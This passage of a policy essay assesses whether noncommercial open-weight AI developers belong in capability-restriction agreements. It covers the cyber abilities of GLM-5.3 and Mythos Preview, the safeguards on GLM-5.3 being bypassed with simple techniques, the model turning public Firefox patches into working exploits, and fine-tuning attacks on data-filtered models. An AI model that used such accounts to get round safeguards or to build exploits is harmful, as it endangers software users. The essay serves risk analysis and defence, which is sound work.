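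The alternative is to stop outsiders from building such models, which could take a lot of resources. The Knight First Amendment Institute has published an argument that nuclear nonproliferation took treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and was enforceable only because weapons need enriched uranium. AI has no equally scarce ingredient once training becomes cheap. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats adaptation as a complement to controls on what models can do. This makes sense, because a modest delay is worth more if society uses it to adapt.

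Some people reply that no fixed buffer is needed, because defenders will always have better models than attackers. If a newer model can find and fix every vulnerability an older one could exploit, a permanent lead of a few months would be enough. Toner thinks this will work in some cases but shouldn't be the whole plan.

### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), it was the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits, which are programs or web pages that attack software through a flaw in it, from start to finish by itself. Anthropic expected other models to gain this ability soon, so it gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing to let them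 find and fix flaws first. Anthropic did this by its own decision and not under an agreement, but its purpose was the same as aim (b).

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend, mostly on tests of building exploits.

Defenders used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in an early evaluation. Willison quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, as saying that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains that this was a big change because the browser's developers had long considered eliminating exploits unrealistic and had aimed only to make them too expensive for most attackers.

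Comparable closed models reached ordinary customers quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 through its API on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. UK AISI named Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as two of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, though it did not say they were equal. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale in early June, about two months after the restriction began.

General sale did not end the buffer, because a company that runs its own model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban users. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. But the restriction was never a clean test of withholding, because general sale let other developers study a strong rival to Mythos Preview from the third week.

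Open weights took longer. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, a little over four months after Mythos Preview, and released the weights about two weeks later. Axios reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. On tests that Z.ai reported, GLM-5.3 was level with Anthropic's strongest cyber model at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives these figures:

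| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding vulnerabilities) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (attack tasks completed in six hours) | 130 | 247 |

The comparison is with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, so it doesn't show exactly how close GLM-5.3 came to the model that Anthropic first restricted.

Evaluators disagreed about whether the buffer had ended. At the end of September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and has an interest in presenting rival models without safeguards as dangerous, but it based its claim on tests. Epoch AI's cyber index suggests that GLM-5.3 was still short of Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it level with the closed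 frontier of six or seven months before its weights were released. That was January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models.

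GLM-5.3 most likely had some of the abilities that made Mythos Preview alarming, but not the same overall strength. Mythos Preview was so far ahead of trend that if open models follow the closed trend six or seven months behind, they would not match its overall strength until May or June 2027, 13 or 14 months after April 2026. For some individual skills, the lag was less than five months. An agreement that relies on a general lag can therefore fail early for the particular skill its members are worried about.

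GLM-5.3's safeguards did little to extend the buffer. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques did not work on the safeguarded Claude models they tested.

### The Firefox experiments

Epoch AI tested one of these skills under fairly realistic conditions. When developers fix a security flaw in an open-source program, the repaired code is often public before users receive the update. During this delay, called the patch gap, anyone who can work out the flaw from the fix can attack users. Doing so used to require rare expertise. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had produced working exploits for 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches without human help.

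By October an open-weight model could do this too. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 compromised all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information available when each version came out. An attacker could read files on a user's computer just by getting the user to visit a web page. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and no provider's safeguards intervened. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12.

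The $1,000 excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment, so a first-time attacker would pay more than $1,000. The attacks on the newest versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Epoch AI reported and Mozilla fixed on 27 October. The fix should make similar attacks harder. GLM-5.3 failed against Google's Chrome despite a similar amount of spending. Even so, a criminal group could easily afford $100,000, and later attackers would not need to repeat all of the research.

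The result counts against the idea that giving defenders better models is enough. Mozilla had been using a stronger model than GLM-5.3 since the spring and had repaired hundreds of flaws with it. Attackers with a weaker model could still have broken into every release, partly because of how Mozilla published its fixes. More repairs can make this worse, since each published fix gives attackers something to study. In April, Chmura predicted in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026) that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase over the following months. Ament and colleagues' experiments show that an open-weight model can carry out such attacks, but they don't measure how often criminals carry them out.

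Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. This might still be too slow against a model that needs less than two days. Ament and colleagues also recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, which does not require years of engineering. If browser makers do this, D for this weakness could be only a few months longer than the time they had. Software that users update rarely, such as the control systems of power stations or hospitals, would need far longer.

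Other defenders were also under strain by the autumn. Epoch AI's July newsletter had reported a jump in vulnerability disclosures after Mythos Preview, and a wave of critical flaws that people called Black October followed. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw the pressure on security teams as a sign that the system was working, because more people were repairing more software. He also expected the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. Neither observation separates the effect of open models from that of closed ones.

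Z.ai has a serious argument that early release shortens the time defenders need. Baptista and Chen report that the company presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to restricted access, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too. Z.ai has listed 2,436 vulnerabilities it found with the model in 269 open-source projects. Project Glasswing didn't directly help small projects that weren't invited. But an open release gives attackers the model on the same day, so it helps only where defenders can find and distribute a repair faster than attackers can build an attack, which was not the case for Firefox in October.

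### Noncommercial models and the three thresholds

No published result shows a noncommercial model with cyber skills close to those of GLM-5.3. Barry ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's cyber index, and Irregular has not seen a stronger open model. The model most likely to come close is MBZUAI's K2 Horizon, which came out days after GLM-5.3's weights. It did worse than the older GLM-5.2 on most general tests, so it is probably weaker at hacking than both of Z.ai's models. However, MBZUAI might have trained it in ways those tests don't reveal.

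If K2 Horizon's general lag of ten to thirteen months also applies to cyber skills, a noncommercial developer would match Mythos Preview with a model of its own between February and May 2027. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, and adding those months moves the range to between September and December 2027. These dates would matter if defenders still needed more time and no company had already published a comparable model. A noncommercial developer could match Mythos Preview sooner by downloading a company's weights, but it would add to the danger only if it made them more capable or easier to misuse.

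The next table applies the three thresholds to the noncommercial models' lags at release. It assumes that enmity is at its maximum and that followers gain 14 ECI points a year during a pause.

| Developer's starting point | Lag (months) | Members spend 6 months on precautions | Defenders need 18 more months | Members pause for 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company weights, as with Intern-S1 | 6–7 | Too far behind, narrowly | Matters | Matters |
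| Own training, as with K2 Horizon | 9.5–13 | Too far behind | Matters | Matters |
| Own training, as with Apertus 1.5 | 25–40 | Too far behind | Too far behind | Too far behind, narrowly |

Premise 3 holds in the first column, because no noncommercial developer in the table could upset a six-month testing rule. Most of what companies agreed to in 2026 was closer to such a rule than to a long pause. The premise fails for K2 Horizon if members want a delay of a year or more. The exact threshold then depends on how fast defenders work, which nobody has measured well. No lag is long enough to protect an agreement to withhold something permanently, but such an agreement could still gain two or three years of delay if Apertus were the nearest outsider.

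## Whether commercial open models make noncommercial ones irrelevant to agreements

According to Premise 4, companies that publish open models would upset an agreement before any noncommercial developer could. As long as Moonshot and Z.ai publish the weights of stronger models, a weaker model from a university offers an attacker or a rival developer nothing new. This depends on what the companies keep publishing.

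### The added-effect test

The added effect of a release is the difference it makes given what is already available. The test comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, who called this difference marginal risk. They thought that much of the debate lacked a comparison. An open language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for example, but so can the internet. Their test has six steps:

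1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Establish how much of the risk exists without open models.
3. List the existing defences.
4. Work out what open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues examined seven published misuse studies and found six incomplete by this standard. They then applied it to two threats themselves and found that open models added considerably to the problem of fake sexual images, because users could fine-tune them to depict a specific person. The models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed that the finding about software flaws is now out of date.

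A simplified version is enough for agreements. Let A be the ability of the best model that an attacker can already use without effective safeguards, and M the ability of the new model after users have stripped out its safeguards. Then

added effect = M − A, or zero if M is below A.

The best open-weight model usually sets A, because developers of closed models can refuse requests and ban users. Each dangerous skill needs its own comparison, since a model can be mediocre overall but strong at one of them.

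Releases that each look harmless can add up to a large increase in capability. Suppose developers accept any release that adds no more than two points on Epoch AI's scale to the best open model. After ten releases, open models can be 20 points stronger, the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, even though every release passed the test. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. Developers can prevent it by combining the test with an absolute limit that doesn't move when a new model comes out.

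### While companies keep publishing

Premise 4 mostly holds today. Meta's stronger Llama 3.3 70B was already available when Apertus 1.5 70B came out, and the stronger GLM-5.2 was already available when K2 Horizon came out. In both cases, an attacker would have had little reason to pick the noncommercial model.

Thinking Machines has already used this reasoning to justify releasing its Inkling models, which were not at the frontier. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how it fine-tuned versions of the models to comply with harmful requests and tested them on biological, chemical and cyber tasks. These versions remained comparable to existing open models, so the company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk. It also considered whether Inkling would make existing abilities easier to use, for instance because it was easy to customise. A weaker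 model could fail that part of the assessment if it ran on much cheaper hardware.

Specialised training is a more serious exception. A laboratory that starts from the strongest company weights and adds expertise in one field can publish a model unlike any that a company has published, even though the model's general ability comes from the company. Shanghai AI Laboratory's extra scientific training made Intern-S1 better at science questions than the Qwen3 model it started from, though this doesn't show that Intern-S1 was dangerous or better at science than every other open model.

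Companies will probably keep publishing open weights for now. The July 2026 industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), likened open weights to the open-source software that supports most of the internet. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI were among the companies that urged Washington not to restrict open weights. However, Meta and Alibaba have retreated from open weights at times, so a company's promise to defend openness is weak evidence that its next model will be open.

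### If companies join an agreement or stop publishing

Suppose every strong company stopped publishing weights in early December 2026. The existing weights would remain available, so A would stay where it was, and a noncommercial developer would have to pass that level before its releases added anything. If its lag behind the frontier stays constant,

months until it passes the last company weights = its own lag − the companies' lag when they stopped.

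Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the frontier in early December 2026. A developer with K2 Horizon's lag of 9.5 to 13 months would pass that model's level after roughly six to ten months, between June and October 2027. A developer with Apertus 1.5's lag would need 22 to 37 months. A pause at the frontier would not directly change these times, because the developer only has to reach levels that the leaders have already passed. But a pause could lengthen them by leaving less new research to copy.

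An institute that improves the companies' last weights could add something much sooner, because it would start at level A and any improvement in a dangerous skill would put its model above that level. Before the companies stopped releasing weights, their next release would usually have overtaken such a model within months, but after they stopped, it could remain the best open model for years.

The same change happens if companies keep publishing models but agree on a ceiling, such as not releasing the weights of any model that can build browser attacks without human help. The first outsider to cross the ceiling then has a large added effect, even if it is far behind the closed frontier. Premise 4 is therefore false once an agreement covers every company that could cross the ceiling first. Until then, one strong company outside the agreement keeps the premise true. The importance of noncommercial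 developers would rise late and suddenly, when the last of those companies signed.

Members of an agreement could also use an outsider's release as a reason to leave, arguing that their own restraint achieves nothing if a comparable model is already public. Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026, when an American export-control order led it to switch off two models worldwide. The Next Web reported that the company called the order disproportionate and said the restricted capability was widely available from other models, including GPT-5.5. An open model from a state institute would support the same argument, and nobody could withdraw the model to restore the agreement.

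There is some pressure for the kind of agreement that would make this matter. Willison describes another letter from July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which 1,324 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The letter is not about open weights, but a serious attempt to slow the leading developers would soon have to deal with anyone who kept publishing open models.

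### If a state pays for a replacement

If the companies stopped releasing open models, governments and businesses would have no new ones. Lambert expects every wealthy nation to treat AI as a matter of influence and national security, and thinks most of them can probably gain a foothold only through open models. Without new models from companies, a government would have a stronger reason to fund an institute that released them.

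Matching the last weights that companies released would also get cheaper. About three months after the companies stopped releasing them, those weights would be six months behind the frontier, and the final training run to match them would cost an estimated $75 million to $650 million under the earlier assumptions about compute and distillation. If the cost of a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 4.2 a year, matching them a year later would cost about $18 million to $155 million. The upper figure is close to Ai2's whole five-year award, and a rich state could easily pay it.

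Money alone might not be enough, as Falcon 180B showed. But a replacement could start from the companies' last weights or distil from them, an advantage TII lacked. It would need only to surpass those models, not to reach the frontier, and premise 4 would fail as soon as it surpassed them.

An agreement that covered only companies would give governments another reason to use an institute, because the institute could continue work that companies had promised to stop. To close this loophole, the rules would have to depend on what a model can do, not on who owns its developer.

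Nobody has good evidence about how likely such a project is. The risk arises only if companies reach a broad agreement and a government decides to replace them. Such an agreement would make replacing them more attractive.

### What noncommercial developers do about safety

TII promised to publish a safety framework but apparently hadn't done so by late 2025. Signatories of the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) made this promise. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had twelve published frameworks, including one from the Abu Dhabi company G42 but none from TII. TII could reply that its small recent models aren't frontier AI, but it did sign the commitments.

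Shanghai AI Laboratory has done more without signing. Version 2.0 of its framework, published with Concordia AI in July 2026, sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes in areas such as biological threats and cyberattacks, and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. Concordia and Z.ai then adapted the framework for open weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends setting lower capability limits for open models than for closed ones, and judging a model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it through fine-tuning.

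Ai2 and the Swiss AI Initiative emphasise openness. *Open by design* presents the release of models, data and methods as the purpose of Ai2's new computing cluster, and EPFL plans regular updates to make Apertus more capable. Neither announcement specifies a level of ability at which the developer would withhold a model. This omission matters little while their models are far behind the frontier, but it leaves no public commitment to withhold models if they catch up.

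The most useful precedent is technical. EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested whether a developer could keep dangerous biological knowledge out of an open model by removing it from the training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens. The filter worked in two stages:

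1. A program searched each document for terms from a list of technical vocabulary. It passed about 92% of the documents, which contained fewer than two of the terms.
2. A small language model reviewed the rest and decided which were harmless enough to keep.

The strictest version skipped the review and removed everything the word search had flagged. The review took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

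O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on biology questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. When the models could not compare the answer options, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general abilities. The team also tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as the best safeguards that developers add after training.

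Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, blocked this attack, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with dangerous information in the prompt. The models were also far from competitive, with training compute of about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of Olmo 3 32B's.

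*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports mixed results from later work. Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering, but OpenAI found one version ineffective on its open-weight gpt-oss. It is also unclear whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, because the two use much of the same knowledge. Filtering could therefore lower a noncommercial model's added effect in biology, but it offers much less protection against the abilities that made GLM-5.3 worrying.

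Filtering training data protects a model's weights, but fully open developers also publish their data and code, so someone could put the removed documents back and train the model again. If this cost as much as training Apertus 70B, it would take about $12 million, which is too much for most criminals but not for a state.

### Whether to include them now

The strongest reason to leave noncommercial developers alone is the research they make possible. Kapoor and colleagues point out that some safety research needs only a model's weights, but tracing its biases to their source also requires the training data. *Deep Ignorance* needed models that differed only in their training text, and companies rarely publish anything like that. Casper and colleagues argue that a science of open-weight safety depends on openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights. A rule that discouraged this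 research could leave an agreement's members with fewer ways to make their own models safe.

Compliance also takes a larger share of a small team's budget than of OpenAI's, though some of the technical work is cheap. The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* took 17 hours on two chips, or about $70 at $2 per GPU hour, and the same attack on a 70-billion-parameter model would cost perhaps $700. Filtering the training data took about 2,900 GPU hours. If the cost grows in proportion to the text, filtering Apertus' 15 trillion tokens would have cost about $160,000, a little over 1% of the cost of its final training run.

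Paying people is the larger expense. Thinking Machines brought in four outside organisations to test Inkling, and a university would have to find similar specialists or train its own. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) calls on researchers to record how burdensome and how informative each test is, so that regulators can choose the less burdensome of two equally informative tests. Such comparisons would help noncommercial developers most. A short comparison with existing open models should be enough for a model that is clearly weaker than what people can already download.

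However, releasing open weights by mistake cannot be undone. In biology, even a late release could do great harm. Anthropic worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take several years at best to develop and distribute. If a developer joins an agreement only after publishing such a model, it is too late to prevent that harm.

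Terms are probably easier to agree on before a developer is near the frontier. If Ai2 or EPFL promised today not to publish models with certain abilities, they would have to change almost nothing, because their models don't have those abilities. After a government has paid hundreds of millions of dollars for a model and announced a release date, the same promise would mean cancelling a national project. The members would also have less time to negotiate.

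But early terms may not last. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's safety policy since September 2023. Noncommercial developers could commit now to a few stable obligations, such as testing a model with its safeguards removed and consulting others before releasing anything stronger than existing open weights. They could work out the details of the tests later. METR has drafted an example safety framework for "pre-frontier" developers, which could save them some of the work.

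A light commitment that becomes stricter when a noncommercial developer's releases start to matter is better than full membership now or complete exclusion. Full membership would bring little immediate benefit and might divert scarce staff from research, while exclusion would leave no commitment in place when the companies' position changed.

### A promise that takes effect near the frontier

Such a commitment could depend on how far a model is behind the frontier. For example, a developer could promise to follow the members' rules for any model less than six months behind. K2 Horizon would have been exempt at launch, while a model like Kimi K3 would have been covered. Tse and colleagues recommend a similar scale, with the most intensive testing and an outside audit for models beyond the closed frontier, standard tests for models level with it, and only simplified evaluation and self-governance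 for models well below it.

How far a model is behind the frontier is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Claude Fable 5 went on sale in early June 2026, so under a six-month rule any developer could publish an equally capable model without restrictions from early December. The rule would give defenders time, but it could not protect an agreement to withhold an ability for longer than six months. It would work better during a pause, because the frontier would stop advancing and outsiders would get closer to it, so the rule would start to restrict them.

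The developer and the members would also have to agree on how to measure the distance. The choice of statistical rule alone can roughly halve a model's measured lag, and Epoch AI doesn't score Olmo or Apertus. Only the companies know how strong their unreleased models are, and a general score might not show that a model is unusually good at biology or hacking.

Timing is another problem, because a developer learns how strong its model is only after paying for most of the training, when the pressure to publish is greatest. A trigger based on planned training compute would apply earlier, but any threshold low enough to cover Kimi K2.5 would also have covered Apertus, which used slightly more compute and was far less capable.

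*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that a model's demonstrated safety and the risks in context should determine how openly it is released. This avoids tying the decision to a moving frontier, but it requires more testing from everyone, including developers whose models are plainly weaker than existing ones.

A better trigger would use the added-effect test directly. The stricter rules would apply when a model, with its safeguards removed, was better at a dangerous skill than any open-weight model already available. While companies kept publishing, most noncommercial releases would fall below that line and need only a quick comparison. If the companies stopped, the line would stay still and noncommercial developers would reach it as their models improved, so nobody would need to renegotiate. The promise would also need an absolute limit for each skill, to stop a series of small improvements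 from adding up to a dangerous model.

Even this version depends on honest testing and on a developer keeping its word after a government has paid for the model. TII's lack of a framework is a reason to make the first obligations small and easy to check. A funder could also write them into the grant, so the developer accepts them before it gets the computers.
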